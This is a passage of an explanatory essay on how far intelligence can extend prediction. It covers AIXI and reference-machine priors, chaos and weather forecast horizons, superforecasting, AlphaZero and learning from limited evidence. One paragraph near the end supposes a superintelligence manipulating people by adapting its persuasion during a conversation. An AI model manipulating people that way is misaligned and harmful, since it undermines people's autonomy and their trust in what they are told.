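These results matter less in practice because the hardest sequences would take an extremely long time to generate. Legg proves that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, except perhaps for some early digits. For the hundredth digit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps. But the predictor is only guaranteed to succeed eventually, and it needs far more computation than anyone could supply. After 100 digits, it would have to run about 10³⁰ programs for about 10³⁰ steps each. A compact method may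 therefore be able to learn all the sequences people are likely to meet, but Legg's proof does not show that such a method could be fast.

### Does any predictor beat chance?

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. For example, three coin tosses can come out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, after two heads the third toss is as likely to be tails as heads, and no forecaster can do better than 50%. The same is true after a thousand heads. If all sequences were equally likely, Solomonoff's learner would have no advantage over a forecaster who always said 50%.

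In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to assuming that the world consists of fair coin tosses, when the real world is far more orderly. People can function on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them to live there, because electrons have the same charge there as on Earth and past experience is still a guide to the future.

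Yudkowsky argues that some predictors are plainly more general than others in orderly worlds. A rule that always gives heads a 73% probability works for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule works for a coin of any bias but misses the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, which a person would notice. Solomonoff's learner would find any pattern whose program was much shorter than the available data. If the world turned out to be random, the learner would do only slightly worse than the stubborn forecaster, because "fair coin" has a short program and the learner's total loss over all time would be at most that program's length in bits.

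Yudkowsky refutes the claim that no predictor can be better than another, but he concedes that the ranking of predictors depends on what the world is like. No theorem proves that the world is orderly. The evidence for order is that patterns have continued in the past, which will persuade only someone who already expects the future to resemble the past.

### Choosing the reference machine

Gurevich's complaint about programming languages also applies to reference machines, since changing the machine changes the weights of the explanations. The effect on prediction is limited. If a 500-bit program lets one machine run everything written for another, switching machines adds at most 500 bits to the learner's total loss. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. But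 the choice can matter a great deal in the short run. If the shortest program for a sequence is a million bits long on the chosen machine, the bound on loss guarantees nothing about the first million digits.

For AIXI, the damage can be permanent. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that is biased towards some arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing. About half of the initial weight goes to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then never gives any reward again. An AIXI built on this machine does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to bring more than some tiny reward. Because it never acts, it never finds out whether acting would really end its rewards.

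A very slight bias is enough. If the tiny reward is a thousandth of the maximum, the biased machine needs only about ten extra bits to run any program written for the original one. A forecaster who used the biased machine would lose roughly ten bits in total, but an AIXI agent might lose almost all the reward it could have earned. In another example, the bias favours a policy that gets every third digit of a sequence right. AIXI sticks to that policy and does worse than someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

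A forecaster sees the next toss whatever she predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Threats of later punishment cannot deter AIXI if it maximizes only the next reward.

Intelligence scores depend on the machine just as much. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. They also prove that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

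Exploring more would help the agent escape its initial bias. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually performs close to the optimum on average, whatever the reference machine. But it sometimes must take actions that it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, where it performs as well as possible only because nothing it does makes much difference.

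Researchers could instead look for a natural reference machine, one without arbitrary biases. Markus Müller tried to find one by ranking machines according to how easily they can simulate each other, but he proved that no stable ranking exists. Researchers could require that any new machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but they would then face the same problem in choosing the standard.

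Choosing a reference machine means choosing a prior, which sets what the system assumes at the start. Given that choice, the theory defines the best possible use of the assumptions and the evidence. If the system only predicts, evidence eventually makes up for a poor prior, but if it also acts, a poor prior can keep it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it.

### A bound set by vocabulary

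Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks this dependence reveals a deeper mistake, which is to call software intelligent by itself. He considers this meaningless because what software does depends on the hardware that runs it, and he compares it to Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body. He therefore proposes an upper bound on the intelligence of whole physical systems.

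In Bennett's theory, a system's vocabulary is the set of true-or-false statements that its physical make-up allows it to express. A task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs, and a policy is a statement that restricts what the system does. Several policies may fit the examples the system has seen. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples, and proves that, on his assumptions, the system should choose the weakest policy that fits, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities.

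The weakest policy can differ from the simplest. Suppose a driving system has seen only red lights, and braking was correct every time. "Always brake" and "brake if the light is red" both fit these cases. The first is shorter, but the second is weaker because it leaves open what to do at a green light. Solomonoff's prior would favour the shorter policy, while Bennett's rule would favour the weaker one, which is more useful on the road.

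The most intelligent possible system would always choose the weakest correct policy and have a vocabulary that allows correct policies to be as weak as possible. A vocabulary containing every possible statement would do this, but real systems have finite vocabularies, and a very large one could make tasks intractable. A system's body can therefore limit its intelligence through its vocabulary, however well the system learns.

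Bennett calls his bound objective, but his proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean the environment favours some goals over others. But what counts as equally likely depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of drawing 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white ones. If every number of black balls is equally likely, the urn could easily be almost all black. If every sequence of 1,000 colours is equally likely, the urn is almost certainly close to half black. Bennett's assumption also functions as a prior, so his bound depends on a choice made before any evidence arrives. He expects artificial general intelligence to be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed, but his result does not show how far any existing system is from the bound.

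## How far ahead can any predictor see?

Even a predictor that makes the best possible use of its knowledge may not see far ahead. It could know every law that governs the weather and still be unable to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year. Randomness, missing measurements and chaos can each prevent such a prediction.

Nothing in the present determines a truly random outcome. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the moment when a particular radioactive atom decays is random in this sense, so no knowledge or intelligence would help predict it. Other outcomes depend on something the forecaster hasn't measured. A fast enough camera, for example, might make coin tosses predictable. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially until they ruin the forecast. Better measurements help here too, but even much better ones extend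 the forecast only a little.

In 1814 Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even if exact knowledge of a chaotic system would give exact forecasts, approximate knowledge gives approximately correct forecasts only for a short time. They argue that this holds even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics.

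### How much time better measurements buy

Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once its error is a thousand times as large as at the start. That takes about ten doublings, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the instruments adds another ten doublings, or 20 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require instruments about 10⁵² times more accurate than the first ones.

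The general rule is:

horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives an equivalent formula with an extra constant. A more intelligent forecaster could reduce the initial error by designing better instruments or working out the present state more accurately from the same measurements. But because the horizon depends on the logarithm of that error, each halving of the error adds only one doubling time to the horizon.

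Heninger (2023) works through the example of a pinball bouncing between three disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. If the ball arrives slightly off course, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle and bounces off in a different direction. The gap between the intended and actual paths widens as the ball crosses to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, which is twice the distance between the disks divided by their radius.

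Someone who could aim the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Aiming it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would still let them predict fewer than 12. By the twelfth bounce, the error has grown 244 million times, to 2.4 cm, and the ball may miss the disk. Greater precision wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed and direction less certain as its position becomes more certain. Chaos can therefore make atomic-scale randomness large enough to see.

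*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes a similar experiment with a simple formula. It starts from 0.5, and every second it squares the last number and subtracts 1.9 to get the next one. If the starting value is off by one ten-billionth, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. With a starting value a million times more accurate, it fails after 74 seconds.

Some things remain predictable beyond the horizon. The numbers in that experiment always stay between −2 and 2, and a forecaster can learn how often they fall in each part of the range. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed. But in some systems the statistics also change chaotically, so even these forecasts fail.

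### Does the weather have a fixed horizon?

So far, better measurements have always extended the horizon, if only slightly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a stronger claim about the atmosphere, arguing that some fluids have a finite horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. His three-equation model of chaos from 1963 has no such limit, because a forecaster can predict it as far ahead as desired by making the initial error small enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that Lorenz had the 1969 claim in mind when he asked in 1972 whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

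The argument depends on errors growing faster in smaller atmospheric motions. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within it double faster, and errors in the small eddies within a cloud double faster still. A forecaster who measures finer details therefore gains information that goes out of date more quickly.

In Palmer's simplified example, a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes can predict large storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes adds three and a half days, because errors at the smaller scale that this reveals grow twice as fast. Halving it again adds only one and three-quarter days. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days, however small the boxes become. A forecast with any error, however tiny, therefore fails within two weeks, even though the equations would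 determine the weather forever if there were no error.

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way. Palmer connects the question to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem about those equations. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) reports that simplified theories of turbulence suggest a fixed horizon for flows in three dimensions but not in two. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts of storm-sized weather before errors from the smallest scales do.

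Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In more recent simulations, the limit was about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These simulations compare a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, so they measure the model's predictability, which may differ from the real atmosphere's.

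The horizon also varies with the weather. Palmer describes how forecasters estimate it by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and watching how quickly they diverge. Ganguly argues that no reasoning system can calculate its own exact horizon in every chaotic environment, but he only sketches a proof. Even if he is right, forecasters can still make a useful estimate without calculating the horizon exactly.

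### Fitting the start of a forecast to its end

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit against real weather using GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this process many times, fitting the first two days of weather and then adding three days at a time until they reached 14.

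After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and at least 77% less for every starting time. Vonich and Hakim also fitted 61 of the forecasts to 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns met the usual standard for practical usefulness for 27.5 days and showed statistically detectable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. But the result shows that for each date there was a starting state from which GraphCast would track the real weather for weeks. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in records of the atmosphere, so the measurements available on the day were consistent with a much better forecast.

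Some of the adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast, not errors in the weather records. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. They reduced its error at four days by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and made some of its forecasts worse. Part of the difference may be because GraphCast starts from weather data at two times, while Pangu-Weather can use only one. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments corrected both kinds of error.

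Errors may also grow differently in these networks than in the atmosphere. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) find that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale motion. The networks given every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors. In the networks given only the slow variables, at longer intervals, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself, yet these networks forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that such networks learn the average effect of small-scale motion without tracking it.

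Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that steps forward one hour at a time did so for only 2 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate.

Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors have little effect on large weather patterns. If so, AI models lose little by leaving them out. The slow error growth in GraphCast cannot show whether they are right, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues' results imply that the training data would produce slow growth whether or not the atmosphere has a fixed horizon. So Lorenz's claim has been neither proved nor refuted.

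Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI weather models have refuted it by learning from about 40 years of records and outperforming the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate applied only to one method, in which a forecaster searches for a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next, much like Chollet's table of stored actions. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes, and can apply what they learned from storms in one region to another.

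### Predicting individual lives

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere and measure it all over the world every day, but no one has such equations for a person's life. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues report on the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to find out how well anyone could predict life outcomes from a large social survey.

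The survey had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced. The organisers revealed the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing.

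A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using modern machine learning. The organisers scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

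The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors on the same families. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a cleverer method would not have helped much. The data had six times as many variables as families to learn from, so a team could easily miss a complicated pattern that would show up in a larger survey.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 of the families. They distinguish errors that arise because the survey did not capture what mattered from those that arise because an algorithm had too few cases to learn from. Removing the first kind would require different data, while a better learner could reduce the second kind with the same data. We can't tell from the competition how much of the error was of the second kind, so the low scores are evidence about this survey and the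 methods people tried, but they don't measure how predictable lives are.

### Forecasting world events

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) reviews psychological research on political forecasting to find out what limits on prediction would mean for AI. In an early study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible, arguing that no one could have foreseen the 20th century because it would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

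Participants in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project answered shorter-term questions, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. Most of the best participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise in the subjects, but as a group they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

The project used the Brier score, which adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and other participants 0.37. A forecaster who always gave a 65% probability to what happened would score about 0.25. By the end of the second year, superforecasters scored 0.07, although the difference between years may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

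Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Within that range, better judgment tripled how far ahead people could forecast with the same accuracy. Sotala attributes much of their success to considering many ways an event might happen. One superforecaster had to predict whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. He checked whether scientists could still detect it after so many years, then listed everyone who might have poisoned Arafat or contaminated his remains.

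Sotala thinks AI systems could take this further, since people can usually follow only about three causes at once when they simulate events in their heads. He also stresses the role of feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out. So a field can seem unpredictable because nobody has had the chance to learn its patterns.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people in an ongoing test, ForecastBench. In October 2025 it reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, on a version of the Brier scale where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. It projected that AI systems would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. Catching up wouldn't show that either group was near the limit, since both might be missing the same patterns.

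### Does limited foresight limit intelligence?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that intelligence has an upper limit. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions that achieve one's goals. It concludes that if exponentially more knowledge extends the forecast only a little, even machines with enormous computing power may be only marginally more intelligent than people. Sotala quotes a similar argument from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks growing uncertainty about the future places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.

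The paper itself gives reasons to think that a small advantage in prediction can have large effects. A machine that predicts the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading. A chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. Even if there is a limit to how far ahead any system can predict, one system can still predict events within that limit much better than another.

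Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but concludes that they barely restrict what AI could do. He agrees that no system could plan for every possibility in advance, but experts rarely work that way. A chess player cannot calculate a winning strategy from the first move, and wins by responding to each new position better than the opponent does. An AI system could likewise observe what happens, update its forecast and change its plan.

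In the pinball example, suppose a player could nudge the ball before every bounce and place it within a tenth of a millimetre of the desired path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player would then correct it again. The player could keep the ball bouncing this way for as long as they liked, even though they could predict only three bounces without corrections. Real players keep the ball away from the disks by a simpler method. Heninger notes that professionals catch it on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them.

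According to AI Impacts, which published Heninger's work, this kind of control requires a controller that can influence the system in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and that acts before they grow too large. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the same group, gives the example of seeding clouds to influence the weather, which would need daily adjustments. In an online discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter argues that the more control someone has over events, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Another, in a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable events.

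The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a subtler argument for a limit. They think intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are hard to find, and that leaders may owe their positions to other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts that each gain in intelligence may bring less benefit in a chaotic system, but doubts that the benefit is close to zero.

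Sotala's conclusion is also partly speculative. He infers what AI could do from differences between people and from the limits of human memory, and neither shows how much further a machine could extend a forecast. His argument is strongest when a system can observe the results of its actions and try again. It is weaker for a single irreversible decision or a plan that depends on a long chain of events outside the planner's control.

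People may be one source of such events. AI Impacts reports that errors in predicting chaotic neural activity can become large in less than a second. If that activity affects someone's decisions, even a perfect copy of their brain would soon behave differently from the original. A superintelligence then couldn't use a simulation of someone to find the perfect words to manipulate them. It might still learn how people usually respond and adjust its approach during the conversation, as human persuaders do.

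## What do more computation and a better architecture add when the evidence is fixed?

A system that receives no new evidence can still think for longer, run on faster hardware or use a better method. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that such improvements run out. He is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI able to improve its own intelligence might do so faster and faster until it could decide humanity's fate. Benthall treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence. He models a predictor as a Bayesian reasoner, which updates a prior on data as Solomonoff's learner does. Four factors then determine how well it predicts:

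| Factor | How it could improve | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calculating the update with fewer approximations | A perfect update |
| Speed | Calculating the update faster | The maximum speed of the hardware |
| Prior | Giving the true explanation more weight from the start | The system cannot improve it by itself |
| Data | Making more informative observations | None known, but it depends on the environment |

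A better algorithm can only bring a system closer to a perfect update, so lasting gains have to come from hardware and data, which the system must get from the world around it.

Benthall also shows why this matters for Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall lets resistance rise too. Suppose intelligence is at level I, effort is 2I + 1 and resistance is I + 1. Intelligence then grows by 1.5 units a year at level 1 and by 1.99 units a year at level 99, and the rate never reaches 2. Intelligence still rises without limit in this example, but there is no explosion. Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument", since nobody knows how quickly resistance really rises.

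Benthall is right that no system can do better than a perfect update, but he does not estimate how far real systems are from one. Accuracy and speed are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A perfect update requires weighing every hypothesis, which usually takes far too much computation, so real systems approximate it, and a faster system can compute a better approximation in the same time. The prior is also less fixed in practice. An engineer can try several designs with different built-in assumptions and keep the one that best predicts data held back for testing. Benthall could reply that the engineer is just using data, but even then the better design would have produced a better predictor from the same data.

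### Games in which the rules are all there is to know

Board games are a good test of the argument because a player with unlimited computing power would need only the rules to play perfectly. Any improvement in a program that knows the rules therefore comes from computation or design, not from new evidence about the world.

Computers have found the limit of skill in checkers. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. According to History of Information, the team worked out the results of 39 trillion endgame positions, then showed that every opening leads to a drawn endgame if both sides play correctly. The proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions, partly because many positions are equivalent.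 Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that it still took dozens of computers 18 years.

Schaeffer's earlier program, Chinook, had won the world championship in 1994. According to Science News, the program chose its moves with rules of thumb, much as people do. Finding out what perfect play achieves took another 13 years, although everyone already knew the rules of the game.

Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), which is far too many for such a proof. But a program can still learn a great deal from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that began with random moves and trained without any human games.

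AlphaZero's neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these probabilities and estimates to explore the most promising lines of play, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next search to even better moves.

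After four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It also rediscovered the 12 openings people play most often.

This result is a problem for Benthall's claim that a system cannot collect data by itself. He argues that the system has to interact with whatever it is learning about. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so the games it simulated in memory were as good a source of data as games on a real board.

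A smaller game shows what happens when a player reaches the limit. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own sides of the board. Another program can play perfectly on the boards he used, which ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play. He used the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

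Each tenfold increase in training computation raised the best rating by about 500 points, until the networks played perfectly. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of their games. The gains were smooth, with no jumps that might have indicated a key insight. On the 9 by 9 board, one graphics card could train a nearly perfect player in about three hours.

The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that pattern held up to 19 by 19, perfect play would take nearly 300 million times as much computation as on the 9 by 9 board, or about 100,000 years on the same graphics card. The rules are the same on both boards, but the limit is within practical reach only on the smaller one.

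Jones also found that a player with ten times more training could search about 15 times less before each move and play just as well. He suggests that training and search are so easy to exchange because search has to deal only with the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

Whether these gains diminish depends on how they are measured. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of Elo points, so each extra hour of training adds fewer points than the last. But Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of winning. By that measure, ten times the computation makes Jones's Hex players about 18 times stronger. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relationship between computation and strength in Connect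 Four and Pentago.

Nobody can use the same method to measure how far chess engines are from perfect play. According to Silver and colleagues, experts believe perfect chess is a draw. The strongest engines now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, and tournament organisers usually make them start from unbalanced positions. The draws suggest that the engines rarely make a mistake that changes the result. They are weaker evidence that the engines play almost perfectly in every position, since two engines with the same blind spot would also draw. Frequent draws also compress the Elo scale, so a large difference in skill can produce only a small difference in rating.

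Another advantage games have over most problems is that a program can always determine who won. Ord thinks it is unclear whether even unlimited computation would let current AI systems succeed in fields where no program can reliably grade their answers.

### Information that a limited observer can use

AlphaZero's success is puzzling for information theory. Its network contains megabytes of knowledge about chess, yet a short program with the rules and the training method can generate all of it. The network therefore contains hardly more information than that program, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure misses what AlphaZero learned because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

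They propose a measure for observers with limited computation. From all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, they choose the one with the lowest sum of program length and expected log loss. They call the length of that program epiplexity, and it measures how much structure the observer can extract from the data. Its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to the observer. Some of this apparent randomness may be real noise, and the rest comes from patterns that the observer lacks the computing power to find.

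A pseudorandom number generator can turn a secret 256-bit key into a million binary digits that look like coin tosses. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key, find the one that matches the digits seen so far and predict the rest, so for this observer the digits contain at most about 256 bits of randomness. If the assumptions behind modern cryptography are correct, an observer with realistic computing power would find hardly any structure in the digits, which would contain almost a million bits of randomness for that observer. Neither more digits nor a somewhat faster computer would help the second observer.

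In other cases, computation produces patterns that a limited observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict its state 48 steps later.

- With rule 15, the pattern repeats, and the models soon learned to predict it.
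- With rule 30, the result looked completely random to the models, and they made no progress.
- With rule 54, the models kept improving as they trained, because the rule produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways.

All three rules are equally short, so the length of a rule does not reveal how much an observer can learn from its results.

Finzi and colleagues also measured how much extra computation the models needed when they lacked some knowledge. The models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. They eventually learned to infer the hidden cells from the parts of the answer they had already seen. The computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the models were trying every possibility. Under that strategy, each hidden cell doubles the work, so revealing ten hidden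 cells would cut the computation about a thousandfold.

The order of the data can matter as well. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order is harder to predict, because the models have to work out how the game could have reached that position. The models trained on it had higher log loss but extracted more structure. They were as good as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. Reordering the same evidence can therefore make a learner more capable, even if its immediate predictions get worse.

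Computation can extract only a limited amount of structure from a fixed set of observations. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much a model could extract from a fixed dataset as its computing budget kept growing, assuming that the usual formulas relating log loss to model size and data would continue to hold. The amount approached a maximum that only a larger dataset could raise. Benthall's argument is therefore stronger for data that a system has to collect from the world than for data it can generate from known rules.

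Finzi and colleagues mention a possible exception. With vastly more computation, a much shorter program might predict natural data by simulating the laws of physics from which everything else follows. They think this would take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how much an extremely intelligent mind could learn from very little evidence. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. Over a month and a half, they send about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years.

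People work out from the first two pictures that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space, and they begin to infer its physics. After the third, they have to correct their theory of how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, since on average one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But that limit is high, because a theory with a prior probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needs only about 1,000 bits of favourable evidence to become a serious contender, and a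 single webcam picture can contain millions of bits.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless for discovering the laws of gravity. A few frames might be enough to show that the apple is three-dimensional and accelerating, but a 21st frame of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first 20. Extra pixels may not help either, since even a 400-megapixel photograph shows nothing if the lens cap is on.

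The video also wouldn't show that masses attract each other. If two 100-gram apples hung half a metre apart, with no other forces acting on them, gravity would move each by less than two billionths of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. On video, two apples would fall side by side, which could be explained by the ground exerting a constant force on everything or by the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to assume an enormous mass outside the picture. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction between two balls only because he used a specially built apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

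Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and a field of grass were generated by software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from these pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to consider a theory. Solomonoff's learner already has general relativity on its list before it sees any frames, so for an ideal mind the important question is how much weight the evidence gives the theory, not whether the mind considers it. When theories predict exactly the same pixels, only the prior can separate them, as with the two rules that fit 2, 4, 6, 8, and thinking for longer doesn't help. If general relativity takes 500 more bits to write down than a rule that objects accelerate downwards at a constant rate, it will stay 2⁵⁰⁰ times less likely until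 someone observes a difference, such as the slight bending of starlight as it passes the Sun.

Yudkowsky could reply that the frames contain subtle clues, since any correlation between a pixel and the laws of physics is evidence. He suggests that the way a blade of grass bends might be enough. But titotal points out that the bend also depends on the grass's mass, density and cell structure, none of which the camera can measure. Nobody can calculate how much an ideal mind would learn from such clues, because no computer can carry out the ideal method.

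These objections don't refute Yudkowsky's broader claim that people use evidence inefficiently. Titotal agrees that an AI with the same experimental results people had could discover the laws of physics much faster than they did, and that a real AI would have far more evidence than a few pictures. More computation could help it think of the right theory and design the right experiment sooner, but someone would still have to carry out the experiment.

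### What an architecture fixes

The benefit of extra computation also depends on a system's architecture, which builds in assumptions. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's type of network was well suited to Go, where a pattern of stones works the same way anywhere on the board. It seemed less suited to chess, where pawns move differently from their starting squares and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still became stronger than leading programs in both games.

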